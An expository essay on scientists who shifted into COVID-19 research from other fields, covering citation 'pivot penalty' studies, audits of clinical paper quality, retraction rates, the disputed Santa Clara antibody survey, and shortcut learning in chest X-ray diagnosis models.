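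The result varies by field. When Hill and colleagues calculated the slope separately within each field, it was negative in 89.5% of fields for other papers from 2020 but in only 59.5% for COVID-19 papers. Some fields had as few as 20 COVID-19 papers, so chance must account for many of the exceptions, and a tiny field counts as much as clinical medicine in these percentages. Even so, 59.5% is not far above the 50% expected if pivot size made no difference. The penalty is well established for COVID-19 research as a whole, but it may not have existed in every field.

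Hill and colleagues' findings also help test Pai's complaint that special grants were attracting people with no background in infectious disease. In 2020, papers with large pivots were much less likely than others to acknowledge a grant, and the difference was especially large for COVID-19 papers. Most researchers who moved from distant fields that year seem to have done so without grant funding for the work. But the special grants had hardly had time to produce papers, so later years might look different.

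### Reputation and missing expertise

The penalty may arise because scientists pay less attention to people they have not heard of, in which case outsiders' papers could be just as good as anyone else's. Hill and colleagues tested this by comparing papers by the same author in the same journal, where roughly the same readers would see the author's usual and unusual work. Across all of an author's papers, going from a pivot of 0 to 1 lowered the chance of a hit by 4.1 percentage points. Within a single journal, the drop was 3.1 points, or 26% smaller.

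It is uncertain how much of the penalty comes from reputation and how much from lack of expertise. The 26% estimate for reputation may be too high, because the same editors accepted all the papers in a journal, so comparing those papers removes some real differences in quality along with the differences in audience. But the estimate may also be too low, because a broad journal has many groups of readers, and a physicist well known to its physicists may be unknown to its biologists.

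Evidence from early-career researchers counts more strongly against reputation as the main cause. People in their first three years of publishing have little reputation to leave behind, yet when Hill and colleagues compared papers by the same researcher, a full pivot lowered impact by 5.0 percentage points in this group. The drop was 3.1 points for people with at least ten years' experience. The estimates are too imprecise to show that early-career researchers lose more impact, but there is no sign that they lose less.

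*The Costs of Early-career Disciplinary Pivots* (Xiang, David and colleagues, 2026) examined 171,347 PhD applications to one large American university from 2013 to 2023, of which 38.5% were for a different subject from the applicant's last degree. After adjusting for grades and other differences, it found that an average-sized move lowered the chance of admission by 0.8 percentage points from a base of 15%. Students who enrolled after such a move were also slower to finish. At any given time, their graduation rate was 10.7% lower than that of students who had stayed in their subject.

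The slower graduation seems to come from missing knowledge, since these students had coursework to catch up on and no scientific reputation to lose. The lower admission rate is harder to interpret, because committees may simply have distrusted unfamiliar applicants. A letter from someone who published in the new field seemed to remove about three quarters of the admission penalty, although on the main measure that result could be due to chance. Such a letter might reassure a committee, or it might indicate that the applicant had already begun to learn the subject.

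Xiang and colleagues found no difference between the two groups in publications or citations after enrollment. This suggests that several years of training can remove the disadvantage, as one would expect if a lack of expertise caused it. However, the university may have admitted students from other subjects only when they were unusually promising. Either way, their situation was very different from that of a professor who wrote a COVID-19 paper in April 2020 after a few weeks of reading.

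Hill and colleagues have no direct measure of expertise. Their closest measure is how conventional a paper's sources are, based on whether other papers often cite the same journals together. Highly cited papers tend to combine mostly familiar sources with a few surprising ones. Papers with large pivots have the surprising sources but lack the familiar base, which fits Levy and Varley's idea that trespassers miss what a field takes for granted. But among papers with middling conventionality, adjusting for both conventionality and novelty shrank the penalty by only about 3%, so the journals outsiders cite together capture little of what they lack.

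The evidence that missing expertise causes the penalty is mostly indirect. Reputation explains too little of the penalty, which appears even among people with hardly any reputation and seems to disappear after long training. Lack of expertise is therefore the most likely main cause, though none of these studies examined whether the papers contained mistakes a specialist would have avoided.

### The hope of rare breakthroughs

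A lower average might be worth accepting if outsiders occasionally produced something extraordinary. Fields do sometimes gain a great deal from newcomers. Xiang and colleagues mention the physicists who helped to found molecular biology and the psychologists who changed how economists think about decisions. If large pivots were high-risk and high-reward, they would be common among both the failures and the very best papers.

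Hill and colleagues found that papers in the lowest tenth for pivot size were about three times as likely as those in the highest tenth to be among the 10% most cited, and about seven times as likely to be among the top 0.1%. Xiang and colleagues found that students who had changed subject were no more likely than others to be among the most cited in their year. Some scientists do succeed after changing fields, but people remember the successes and keep no similar list of failures, such as physicists who tried biology and got nowhere.

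However, citations may be a poor guide to originality, and some researchers measure disruption instead. They call a paper disruptive if later authors cite it without also citing the older work it drew on, as though it had made that work unnecessary. *Is Innovation Becoming Less Disruptive?* (2026), a review of such studies, describes one by Yang (2025) that covered 1.4 million scientists. An increase of one standard deviation in topic switching made a paper 39% more likely to be disruptive.

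This is the best statistical evidence in favor of outsiders, but it may partly result from how disruption is measured. If a physicist's paper on epidemics cites mainly physics journals, epidemiologists who use the paper will have little reason to cite those sources too. The paper could then count as disruptive even if it replaced nothing in epidemiology.

Novelty is another candidate. Liu, Bu and colleagues (2020), in *Pandemics are catalysts of scientific novelty*, analyzed 98,981 coronavirus papers published from 2018 to 2020. They extracted genes, proteins, diseases and similar terms from each title and abstract, then used a language model trained on medical papers to estimate how closely each pair of terms was related. They measured a paper's novelty as the share of its pairs that were unusually far apart. After a country recorded its first COVID-19 case, the average novelty of its coronavirus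 papers rose by 0.53 standard deviations. During the pandemic, papers were also more novel when more of their authors were working together for the first time.

Novelty was almost bound to rise when a new disease arrived and researchers began to study its links to other topics. Liu and colleagues did not check whether the more novel papers came from outsiders, and first-time collaborators can all be virologists. Their measure also does not distinguish good ideas from bad ones, since a paper that links the virus to an unlikely drug is novel whether or not the drug works.

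Gains in novelty and disruption can't be added together as signs of a breakthrough. *Innovation by Displacement* (2025) reports that across about 41 million papers, the more novel ones were usually less disruptive. They tended to apply an established idea to a new topic without replacing the idea. Many outsiders did this with COVID-19 when they applied a familiar method to an unfamiliar disease. Such work can be useful, but it seldom overturns established ideas.

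### New co-authors and larger teams

Hill and colleagues found that the pivot penalty remained in both large and small teams, and in teams with and without new co-authors, although larger teams and teams with new members generally had more impact. Ballantyne and Dunning had advised outsiders in 2020 to work with people who have the expertise they lack. COVID-19 researchers' papers had 1.5 more authors than was usual in their fields, an increase of 28%, and an unusually large number of those co-authors had never worked together before.

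This counts less against mixed teams than it might seem to, because a new co-author is not necessarily a specialist. Two physicists who write their first paper together about the epidemic are new collaborators, but neither is an expert in infectious disease. Hill and colleagues' measure of pivots also hides some of the benefit of a specialist, because a paper's pivot is the average of its authors' pivots. Three outsiders with pivots of 0.9 produce a paper with a pivot of 0.9, but replacing one of them with a specialist whose pivot is 0.2 lowers the average to 0.67. Any improvement that the specialist brings will then look like an effect of the smaller pivot. A fair test of the advice would compare outsiders who had a specialist on the team with similar outsiders who did not.

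For *Faster alone vs. further together*, Coles, Takayanagi and colleagues (2026) collected 1,537,284 papers on 25 crises, from the September 11 attacks and Hurricane Katrina to COVID-19 and the release of ChatGPT, published within three years of each event. Solo authors published about 100 days sooner than teams, but their papers averaged 6 citations, compared with 15 for teams of two to four people and 25 for teams of five to nine. Each additional author made less difference than the one before, and the benefit of a larger team varied a good deal between crises.

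The 100 days are weaker evidence about haste than they appear, because Coles and colleagues measured the time from the start of a crisis to publication, which combines how soon someone began with how long the work took. A paper published after two years may have been done carelessly in a week. They also cannot tell whether larger teams improve papers, since promising projects may attract more people.

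Coles and colleagues also trained several machine-learning models to predict a paper's impact from 13 characteristics. The best predictor of citations, news mentions and mentions in policy documents was the h-index of the corresponding author, the person who handles correspondence about the paper. A researcher has an h-index of 20 if 20 of their papers have at least 20 citations each. Coles and colleagues describe this as the expertise of the team's leader, but the h-index counts citations on any subject, so a widely cited physicist would have a high one even with no knowledge of epidemics.

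Fame may therefore matter more in a crisis than Hill and colleagues' same-journal test suggests. Reporters and officials who had to choose quickly among thousands of papers could have relied on names they recognized. Coles and colleagues did not measure how far authors had moved from their earlier work, so they cannot distinguish well-known specialists from well-known outsiders or say whether eminent newcomers escape the pivot penalty.

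### Correctness and second attempts

Hill and colleagues also have some evidence from outside academic citations. Inventors were less likely to cite large-pivot papers in their patents, and the stock market placed a lower value on companies' large-pivot patents. Investors have no obvious reason to care whether an inventor is well known in a field, so the lower valuations make it more plausible that large-pivot work was less useful. The main limitation of all this work is that it measures impact, not how often outsiders made mistakes.

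Kao and Reinstein (2025), in *Evaluation Summary and Metrics*, published an outside review of an earlier version of the work for The Unjournal, which commissions public evaluations of research. The anonymous reviewer praised the data, but *Evaluation 1 of "Adaptability and the Pivot Penalty in Science and Technology"* (2025) raises concerns that the rewards of a pivot might come late, that journals' preferences might have changed over time, and that fields might be a better basis for the measure than journals. The Nature version addresses the first and third concerns fairly well, since the penalty is similar whether Hill and colleagues count citations over two, five or ten years, and it remains when they use fields instead of journals. The reviewer also thought the benefits of pivoting deserved more attention. That objection still stands, because an outsider's paper might get few citations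 and yet give a specialist a good idea.

The penalty applies to the first papers after a move. In the worked example, an author whose past citations to journals A, B and C were (6, 8, 0) wrote a paper with citations (0, 3, 4), which had a pivot of 0.52. Adding that paper to the author's record brings the totals to (6, 11, 4), so a second paper with the same citations has a pivot of only 0.25. After a few more such papers, the pivot is close to zero. The COVID-19 data end in December 2020, when most outsiders had written only one or two papers on the disease. Many of them kept working on it for years, and their later work may have been much better.

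The right response depends on what causes the penalty. A Nature editorial published alongside the research argued that science should encourage and reward people who explore new fields, according to Academica's *We must address the "pivot penalty" that affects researchers exploring new fields*. That makes sense if readers unfairly ignore good work by newcomers to a field. If the work is worse because its authors are still learning, rewarding large pivots would produce more weak papers unless the reward also supported the learning.

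In the Kellogg Insight article, Hill and colleagues suggested building up a larger group of scientists with wide-ranging expertise before the next emergency. This fits the evidence that the loss of impact grows as scientists move further from their previous work. A statistician who has already spent a few years on influenza would have a much smaller move to make when a new virus appears.

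## Clinical papers, retractions and the errors of specialists

Several teams used standard checklists to judge the methods, rather than the impact, of clinical papers from the first months of the pandemic. The teams that compared COVID-19 papers with papers on other subjects found the COVID-19 papers clearly weaker. But they did not check whether the authors were outsiders, and many seem to have been doctors writing about patients in their own hospitals.

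### Audits of clinical papers

In *Following the science?*, Quinn, Burton and colleagues (2021) examined papers published up to mid-May 2020 in four leading medical journals (The BMJ, JAMA, The Lancet and the New England Journal of Medicine). Pairs of reviewers rated 34% of the COVID-19 papers at low risk of bias, compared with 73% of the papers on other subjects. There were only 54 COVID-19 papers, but a gap this large is very unlikely to be due to chance.

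Some of the gap comes from the kinds of study the journals published. Randomized trials, which tend to get good ratings, made up 53% of the other papers but only 11% of the COVID-19 papers. Most of the COVID-19 papers were observational, meaning that the investigators recorded what happened to patients without assigning treatment. But among observational studies, only 32% of the COVID-19 papers were at low risk of bias, compared with 61% of the others. Among trials, the figures were 17% and 77%, though the 17% is one trial out of six. If the COVID-19 papers of each type had done as well as the others, a little over 60% would have been at low risk, so the mix of designs explains only about a quarter of the gap.

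The COVID-19 studies were also smaller, with a median of 96 participants against 815 for the others, and shorter, with a median follow-up of 4 weeks against 52. The reviewers could see which papers were about COVID-19, and people were already complaining about the quality of such papers, so the reviewers' expectations may have lowered some of the ratings.

The journals in that audit are unusually selective. *Methodological quality of COVID-19 clinical research* (Jung, Di Santo and colleagues, 2021) covered a much wider range of journals. It matched 539 COVID-19 papers with papers of the same design that the same journals had published a year earlier. The median time from submission to acceptance was 13 days for the COVID-19 papers and 110 days for the others. The COVID-19 papers scored lower on methodological quality for every design with enough papers to compare. Case series, which describe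 a group of patients without a comparison group, averaged 3.3 points out of 5, against 4.3 for the earlier papers. Cohort studies, which follow groups of patients over time, averaged 5.8 out of 8, against 7.1.

Scores on individual checklist items help explain the difference. Among the case series, 57% of the COVID-19 papers had followed patients for long enough, compared with 97% of the earlier papers. That item accounts for about 40% of the gap for case series and about 30% of the gap for cohort studies. Even an expert could not have followed a COVID-19 patient for a year by May 2020. The rest of the gap is harder to excuse, because the COVID-19 researchers were less careful in, for example, choosing which patients to include and establishing what treatment or exposure each patient had had.

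Jung and colleagues also found that COVID-19 case series and cohort studies accepted in less than 13 days scored lower than those accepted more slowly, though other designs showed no such difference. This is some evidence that haste lowered quality, but time to acceptance measures how long the journal took, and authors who had worked slowly could still get a quick decision. Papers in less prominent journals also tended to score lower, so differences between journals may explain some of the apparent effect of speed.

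Two smaller or simpler audits reached similar conclusions. Zdravkovic, Berger-Estilita and colleagues (2020), in *Scientific quality of COVID-19 and SARS CoV-2 publications*, scored original research from one month in three of the same leading journals. The 13 COVID-19 articles met 71.8% of the quality criteria on average, and the 52 others met 91.1%. Even the weaker half of the other articles averaged 85.6%. Yet the COVID-19 articles had a median of 334 citations by August 2020, against 10 for the others, so citations tracked quality poorly that year.

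Raynaud, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *COVID-19-related medical research*, appraised 713 peer-reviewed articles and found 80.8% of them at intermediate or high risk of bias. They had no comparison group, so the figure can't show that COVID-19 papers were worse than usual. They also found that 56% of the peer-reviewed literature was opinion pieces with no data.

### Who wrote the weak papers

All of these teams sorted papers by topic, and none looked up what the authors had published before 2020. The audits therefore don't show whether outsiders or specialists wrote most of the weak papers.

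The types of study suggest that hospital doctors wrote a large share of the COVID-19 papers. Of the 686 that Jung and colleagues assessed, 55% were case series and 86% were retrospective, meaning they used data on past events, typically from medical records. A doctor with a ward full of patients can write such papers quickly, while a physicist or an economist would struggle to get the records. This evidence is indirect, but it fits the Scopus count, in which most of the established COVID-19 authors came from clinical medicine and public health.

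Such doctors are hard to classify. A lung specialist describing patients with severe pneumonia knows the subject well but may have little training in study design. The failings that the audits usually found, such as a poorly chosen group of patients, have little to do with knowledge of viruses or epidemics. Familiar examples of weak clinical work, such as the early studies that seemed to support hydroxychloroquine and ivermectin as treatments, also addressed a medical question.

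Outsiders could enter modeling more easily than other parts of this literature, because it needs no patients. Simulation studies did not stand out as the worst in the sample reviewed by Raynaud and colleagues. The reviewers rated 66% of the 185 simulation studies at high risk of bias, compared with 46% of cohort studies, 73% of case series and 83% of cross-sectional studies, which examine people at a single point in time. They used a different checklist for each type of study, so these percentages are only loosely comparable.

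The gap in quality between published COVID-19 papers and others also partly reflects editors' lower standards for the subject. Editors at the leading journals published small studies with short follow-up because doctors urgently needed any information about the disease. They might have rejected equally weak papers on heart disease from the same authors. The gap could therefore exist even if researchers were doing work of the same quality as before.

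Weak methods were common before the pandemic too. Dennis Gorman, a professor of epidemiology and biostatistics, reviewed 74 COVID-19 papers from leading public health journals and described the results in *Early COVID-19 research is riddled with poor methods and low-quality results* (2024). One paper had more than 11,000 citations. Its researchers had recruited 1,120 people, mostly well-educated young women, over three days, largely through social media. They ran more than 500 analyses, enough to produce many apparent findings by chance. Gorman blames a system that had for decades rewarded researchers for the number of papers they published, and thinks the pandemic made an old problem worse. The same journals had published better work in 2019, which supports his view that the problem got worse.

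### The dispute over retraction rates

Researchers disagreed about whether COVID-19 papers were being retracted unusually often, which seemed to be more dramatic evidence of a problem. Yeo-Teh and Tang warned in 2020 that the number of retractions was high, at a time when PubMed listed only several thousand articles on the disease. *Retraction of Clinical Trials about the SARS-CoV-2 Infection* later repeated the concern. Abritis, Marcus and Oransky of Retraction Watch, which keeps the largest database of retractions, challenged the claim in a short reply. Its title put "alarming" and "exceptionally high" in quotation marks and ended with a question mark.

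There were many retractions mainly because there were so many papers. *Journal Retraction Rates and Citation Metrics* gives 38 retractions among 74,993 COVID-19 papers in November 2020, or about 5 in every 10,000. Furuse (2024), in *Characteristics of retracted research papers before and during the COVID-19 pandemic*, found a rate of 6 in 10,000 among all 24.5 million papers that PubMed lists for 1999 to 2022. The two rates are not quite comparable, because most of the papers in the longer period had been open to criticism for years, while the oldest COVID-19 papers had been out for about ten months. Reaching nearly the same rate so soon could mean that COVID-19 papers were worse, or that critics found their problems sooner.

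Furuse accounted for the difference in the papers' ages by comparing papers from the same years. From 2020 to 2022, COVID-19 papers had a lower retraction rate than papers on tuberculosis, hepatitis C or influenza. Papers on infections as a whole ranked 13th or lower by retraction rate among 18 categories of disease throughout the study, including the pandemic years. Cancer papers usually had the highest rate.

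Furuse's search found only 40 retracted COVID-19 papers, which is certainly too few. *Inconsistent and incomplete retraction of published research* had already identified 46 by December 2020, although 15 of those were preprints, many of which PubMed does not list. Leaving preprints out hides some bad work, but counting withdrawn preprints and dividing by the number of journal articles gives a retraction rate that is too high. The evidence is good enough to reject the claim of an exceptionally high rate among journal articles, but too patchy to give a precise figure.

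An ordinary retraction rate is compatible with the audits' poor results. Journals rarely retract a paper for having too few patients or too short a follow-up, so most of the weak papers that Jung and colleagues scored would never be candidates for retraction.

### The authors of retracted papers

Shi, Abritis and colleagues (2022), in *Characteristics of Retracted Research Articles About COVID-19 vs Other Topics*, looked at who wrote the retracted papers. They compared 138 retracted COVID-19 studies with 380 retracted medical studies on other topics, all published or posted since February 2020. They excluded papers from paper mills, companies that sell fake manuscripts.

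The COVID-19 authors were more experienced than the other group, so the retracted COVID-19 papers were not mainly the work of beginners. Their median first author had published a first paper 9 years earlier, compared with 4 years in the other group. For last authors, who are usually the senior members of a team, the medians were 16 and 10 years. The COVID-19 authors also had higher h-indexes, with a median of 7 against 2 for first authors and 17 against 5 for last authors.

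However, a cardiologist or a physicist with 16 years of publications could still be new to research on epidemics, and Shi and colleagues did not record what the authors had worked on before. The difference may also have little to do with retraction, because Hill and colleagues found that in most fields, scientists who wrote about COVID-19 had longer careers than their colleagues. A proper test would compare scientists whose COVID-19 papers were retracted with scientists whose COVID-19 papers were not.

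COVID-19 modeling studies don't seem to have been retracted unusually often for their number. Modeling made up 13.0% of retracted COVID-19 studies and 1.8% of other retracted studies, which might be a sign of outsiders' mistakes if outsiders favored modeling. But modeling was also much more common in COVID-19 research than in the rest of medicine. Raynaud and colleagues classed 11% of all the COVID-19 publications they found as related to simulation, and simulations made up 26% of the articles they appraised. However, their sample and the sample of retractions cover different periods and types of paper.

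Shi and colleagues suggest that COVID-19 papers received closer outside scrutiny than other papers. Withdrawal came within six months for 82% of the retracted COVID-19 studies, compared with 60% of the others, and editors and publishers were less likely to have initiated it. Both findings fit the idea that readers were finding problems quickly, but preprints complicate the comparison. They made up 37 of the 138 COVID-19 studies and none of the 380 others, and an author can withdraw a preprint without waiting for a journal to investigate.

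The stated reasons for retraction are too vague to establish how often a lack of expertise was to blame. In 61% of the COVID-19 cases, the notice gave no specific reason or mentioned some concern other than misconduct. Only 14.5% cited errors, compared with 27.1% of the other retractions, but many of the papers with vague notices may also have contained errors.

### The Santa Clara antibody survey

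Medical researchers at Stanford made one of the most widely discussed errors of the pandemic's first months, and people outside medicine did much to expose it. On 3 and 4 April 2020, the Stanford team tested 3,330 residents of Santa Clara County, California, for antibodies to the virus, a sign of past infection. The team included Eran Bendavid and Jay Bhattacharya, who both taught in the medical school, and Ioannidis, who later criticized other COVID-19 authors for going beyond their expertise.

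Fifty of the tests were positive, or 1.5%. After statistical adjustments, the team's preprint estimated that between 2.5% and 4.2% of the county's residents had been infected. That was 48,000 to 81,000 people, or 50 to 85 times the number of confirmed cases. These figures implied that the virus killed 0.12% to 0.2% of those infected, making it much less deadly than most experts believed. Estimates from places with large outbreaks were between 0.5% and 1%. The team was soon explaining what its results meant in opinion articles and on national television.

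The trouble was that even a good test sometimes gives a positive result for someone who was never infected. When a disease is rare, nearly everyone tested is uninfected, so a small rate of false positives can produce as many positive results as the disease itself. The usual correction is

share infected = (share positive − false-positive rate) ÷ (sensitivity − false-positive rate)

where sensitivity is the share of infected people whom the test detects. With 1.5% positive, a false-positive rate of 0.5% and a sensitivity of 80%, the answer is about 1.3%. With a false-positive rate of 1.5%, it is zero.

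The team had seen too few false positives to estimate the test's false-positive rate precisely. As The Stanford Daily reported in *Stanford study finds COVID-19 cases were undercounted 50- to 85-fold* (2020), the manufacturer had tried the test on 371 blood samples known to contain no antibodies, and two came back positive. The Stanford team tried another 30 and got no false positives. Two errors in 401 samples is a rate of 0.5%, but the team's calculation from the manufacturer's data gave a range of 0.1% to 1.9%. The table shows what different rates in that range would mean for the survey.

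| False-positive rate | False positives expected among 3,330 uninfected people | Positive tests left over, out of 50 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.1% | 3 | 47 |
| 0.5% | 17 | 33 |
| 1.0% | 33 | 17 |
| 1.5% | 50 | 0 |

Andrew Gelman, a statistician at Columbia University, made this criticism in a blog post, *Concerns with that Stanford study of coronavirus prevalence* (2020). He accepted that some people in the county had been infected, but argued that the survey could not rule out a rate close to zero and so could not support the claim that infections were 50 to 85 times the confirmed cases. He called the errors avoidable and said that the authors owed an apology.

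Other critics found a mistake in the arithmetic. Jeffrey Spence, a postdoctoral researcher in genetics at Stanford, said the team seemed to have divided by the number of participants one extra time when calculating the uncertainty, which made the range much too narrow. Will Fithian, a statistician at Berkeley, agreed and told The Stanford Daily that it was an odd error. The team warned in the preprint that the range would include zero if the false-positive rate was above 2.1%, but the correct threshold was lower.

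The choice of participants was another problem, because they had volunteered in response to advertisements and people who suspected they had been ill had more reason to sign up. One author's wife had also promoted the study on an email list for parents at a local high school. Bhattacharya replied that the team had not authorized the email, that it had attracted people from wealthier and healthier areas, and that the team had responded by slowing recruitment there.

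The team gave more weight to people from underrepresented groups to make the sample resemble the county. This step raised the estimate above the raw 1.5% more than any other. But the team did not adjust for age. It also had only 50 positive tests across 58 ZIP codes, so a few positive results in an underrepresented area could change the estimate substantially.

Gelman and Carpenter (2020), in *Bayesian analysis of tests with unknown specificity and sensitivity*, reanalyzed the figures. They treated the infection rate and the test's false-positive rate and sensitivity as unknowns, then worked out which combinations fitted the survey and the trials of the test. Without weighting, their plausible range for the infection rate was 0 to 1.8%.

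### The team's revision and defense

The Stanford team issued a revised preprint on 27 April with much more information about the test. It reported 16 false positives in 3,324 tests across 13 sets of samples known to have no antibodies. The false-positive rate was still 0.5%, but it was now based on eight times as many tests. If that rate applied to the survey, false positives could not account for all 50 positive results. The new prevalence estimates were 1.2% without weighting and 2.8% with it.

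The critics answered that the false positives were unevenly spread across the sets. *Sensitivity and specificity in coronavirus testing* (Gelman and Vehtari, 2022) lists seven sets with no false positives in 2,412 tests and six with 16 in 912, or 1.8%. The test evidently worked better in some conditions than in others, and nobody knew which conditions the survey resembled. A rate of 1.8% would produce about 58 false positives in Santa Clara, more than the total number of positives. Using only the worst six sets exaggerates the risk of false positives, but a proper analysis has to allow for the variation between sets.

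When Gelman and Carpenter allowed for it, they got a range of 0.1% to 2.1%, assuming the test's accuracy did not vary too widely. With a looser assumption, the upper limit rose to an implausible 16%, because only three sets of samples showed how often the test missed real infections. Another reanalysis, cited alongside theirs in *Predictive values, uncertainty, and interpretation of serology tests for the novel coronavirus*, gave 0.27% to 3.21%. The critics' ranges differed, but all were wide and began near zero.

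The team kept to its main conclusion. The peer-reviewed version, *COVID-19 antibody seroprevalence in Santa Clara County, California* (2021), again gives a weighted estimate of 2.8%, with a range of 1.3% to 4.2%. This estimate implies 53,000 infections, compared with about 1,200 confirmed cases. The range implies about 22 to 68 times as many infections as confirmed cases, and the unweighted estimate implies only about 19 times as many. In the abstract, the team says the virus was probably more widespread than the case count indicated, a much safer claim than the original one. But the abstract also gives a false-positive rate of 0.3% to 0.8%. That range is so narrow that the team still seems to have pooled the sets of samples as if the test worked equally well on all of them.

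Supporters thought the critics had treated the team unfairly. *The Ioannidis Affair*, an article in Scientific American, called the critics' statistical argument absurd, though the magazine later added a correction accepting that the argument about false positives was sound. Others pointed out that different antibody surveys had similar problems. Gelman replied in *MIT's science magazine misrepresents critics of Stanford study* that false positives matter more when fewer people test positive, and that the Stanford study's positive rate of 1.5% was very low. A survey of Los Angeles County found a similar infection rate, but it was not independent confirmation because some of the same researchers had worked on it.

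More independent evidence suggests that the first estimate was too high. In *SARS-CoV-2 seroprevalence and neutralizing activity in donor and patient blood*, Ng, Goldgof and colleagues (2020) used a more accurate test on blood that 1,000 people donated in the San Francisco Bay Area in March. Four samples were positive, but three of those were negative on two other tests, which left a rate of 0.1%. One of 387 hospital and clinic patients who had come in for reasons other than COVID-19 was also positive. These results don't settle the matter, because blood banks turned away people with symptoms and most of the blood was collected a few weeks before the Stanford survey. But they show that unconfirmed positives can be very misleading when a disease is rare.

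In *Assessing Evidence vs. Truth in the Coronavirus Pandemic*, a column for the statistics magazine Chance, Gelman accepted that the Stanford team might still be right about the number of infections. Because tests were scarce, there were certainly many more infections than confirmed cases. The team's mistake was to claim that its survey had established the number. Otazu's BCG preprint had the same fault, but its lead author was from outside the field.

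Haste is only part of the explanation. The team released its results within two weeks of taking the blood, but it had a year to prepare the final version and still did not fully deal with the variation in the test. Gelman blames a lack of statistical expertise. Estimating how common something is from a sample is a statistical problem, and he wrote that the team had involved no experts in statistics and had failed to see that it needed any. This is a harsh judgment, since the team included Ioannidis, who is famous for criticizing the statistics in other people's research.

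The critics included specialists in medicine and public health as well as people from outside those fields. Reason (2020) named Gelman alongside Balaji Srinivasan, a Silicon Valley entrepreneur. Gelman and Fithian were outsiders to infectious disease but specialists in the statistical question on which the result depended. Robert Siegel, a professor of microbiology at Stanford, warned that all the positive results could be false, and a Johns Hopkins review of the survey concluded that the data did not support the claim of dramatic undercounting.

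## Machine-learning researchers who tried to diagnose COVID-19 from chest scans

The Stanford team knew medicine but, in Gelman's view, lacked statistical expertise. The computer scientists who tried to diagnose COVID-19 from chest scans seemed to lack medical expertise instead. They could train a program on thousands of images, but many knew little about how hospitals take chest X-rays or who the patients in the images were. Hundreds of papers on these programs appeared in 2020, many reporting almost perfect results. Reviewers examined the best-documented programs and found none fit for use on patients.

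### Why the task attracted computer scientists

In early 2020 many hospitals were short of PCR tests, which look for the virus's genetic material, and the tests missed some infections. Chest X-rays and CT scans were already routine, and they sometimes showed abnormal lungs in patients whose first PCR test had been negative. A program that read scans reliably would therefore have been very useful.

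The problem also looked familiar, because sorting images into categories is a standard task in machine learning, where a program works out a rule from labelled examples. Researchers could download networks already trained on ImageNet, a large collection of ordinary photographs, and retrain them on chest scans. The US National Institutes of Health had released 112,120 chest X-rays for free before the pandemic, and a new public collection gathered COVID-19 images from journal articles and websites. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, trained a network of the usual kind in only about five hours on a graphics card made for video games.

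By 7 April 2020, less than four weeks after the World Health Organization declared a pandemic, Wynants, Van Calster and colleagues had already found 47 models for diagnosing COVID-19 (*Prediction models for diagnosis and prognosis of covid-19*, 2020). Of these, 34 used medical images. Radiologists built some of the image models, so not all of the work came from outsiders.

### How a model can score well without detecting disease

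Researchers normally set aside some of their images during training and test the finished model on them. This shows whether the model has merely memorized its training images, but not whether it relies on an irrelevant clue found in both sets.

Suppose every COVID-19 scan in a dataset comes from a hospital that prints a small "R" in the corner to mark the patient's right side, and every other scan comes from a hospital that prints a large one. A model that uses only the size of the letter, a clue that computer scientists call a shortcut, would classify all the test images correctly. At a third hospital, which prints a small "R" on every scan, the same model would diagnose COVID-19 in every patient.

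Real collections offered many shortcuts, because the COVID-19 images and the others usually came from different places. Networks are also very good at recognizing where an image comes from. Before the pandemic, in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) trained networks that identified which of two American hospital systems an X-ray came from more than 99.9% of the time. When the team made pneumonia ten times as common in one system's training images as in the other's, the model did better on new images from those two systems, but not on images from a third.

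A model can use a shortcut even when an image doesn't show the lungs. *Common pitfalls and recommendations for using machine learning to detect and prognosticate* (Roberts, Driggs and colleagues, 2020) cites an experiment in which Maguolo and Nanni removed the lung area from X-rays in the public collections. They measured the results by AUC, the chance that a model gives a higher score to a randomly chosen positive image than to a randomly chosen negative one. Guessing gives 0.5, and a perfect model scores 1. The AUC was between 0.92 and nearly 1 for identifying an image's source and 0.68 for "diagnosing" COVID-19.

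Roberts and colleagues found that 16 of the 62 papers they examined closely had used a set of X-rays from children aged one to five for comparison. The COVID-19 patients were mostly adults, so a model could do well by telling children from adults rather than by detecting the disease. Many of the papers did not mention the children's ages.

Models can also use the patient's position as a shortcut. Hospital staff usually X-ray patients standing up, but very ill patients may have to lie down. In MIT Technology Review's *Hundreds of AI tools have been built to catch covid*, Derek Driggs, a machine-learning researcher at Cambridge, described a model that his own group had trained on both kinds of scan. It predicted serious illness from whether the patient was lying down. Other models associated COVID-19 with the typeface that hospitals with many severe cases used to label their scans.

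Another problem was that people merged public collections and released the result under a new name. Roberts and colleagues call these "Frankenstein datasets". The maker of one combined several collections without realizing that one of them already contained another. Researchers who use such a dataset may train and test a model on the same images without knowing it. In one of the 62 papers, the researchers described a test as independent even though the test collection included both of their training sets.

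### The test at new hospitals

DeGrave, Janizek and Lee measured how much of the reported success came from shortcuts. DeGrave and Janizek were medical students working on doctorates in computer science, according to Physics World's *Machine-learning models that detect COVID-19 on chest X-rays are not suitable*. Developers usually published instructions for building their models rather than the models themselves, so the team trained its own using the common method.

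The team assembled two collections. The first imitated those in the published work, with the 112,120 X-rays from the National Institutes of Health as negatives and 408 images from the new public collection as positives. The second was meant to be fairer because all of its images, 96,270 negatives and 1,596 positives, came from hospitals in one region of Spain.

When the team tested the models on new images from the collection used in training, the AUC was above 0.99. On images from the other collection, it fell to 0.76 for models trained on one collection and 0.70 for those trained on the other. Since guessing gives 0.5, the models lost roughly half of their advantage over guessing in the first case and 60% in the second. DeGrave and colleagues say the model for the first collection lost half of its predictive performance. This doesn't mean that the share of correct diagnoses halved.

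The Spanish collection did not produce the more reliable models the team had expected. Its negative images came from one hospital and its positive images from several, and the images dated from different periods. These differences were evidently enough to create new shortcuts, so choosing images from one region is too weak a safeguard.

The team found little support for other explanations for the drop. The performance of simpler networks, which some researchers thought less prone to shortcuts, fell just as much. The gap also remained when the team counted a Spanish image as positive only if a radiologist had noted signs of COVID-19. This restriction addressed the possibility that the positives in the first collection, which came largely from journal articles, might have shown more obvious disease than the Spanish ones, some of which might have shown none.

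The team then looked for which shortcuts the models used. Maps of the areas that most affected a model's answer sometimes highlighted the lungs, but they also highlighted the edges of the image, arrows, and the letters marking left and right. To test whether the letters mattered, the team swapped them between a positive and a negative X-ray. The model had put the negative image's chance of showing COVID-19 at about one in a million. After the swap, it put the chance at about 50%. Swapping random patches of the same size had a smaller effect in all but a handful of 1,000 trials. In another negative image, moving the patient's shoulders to the top corners, where they tended to be in the COVID-19 images, raised the model's estimated odds of disease more than 600-fold.

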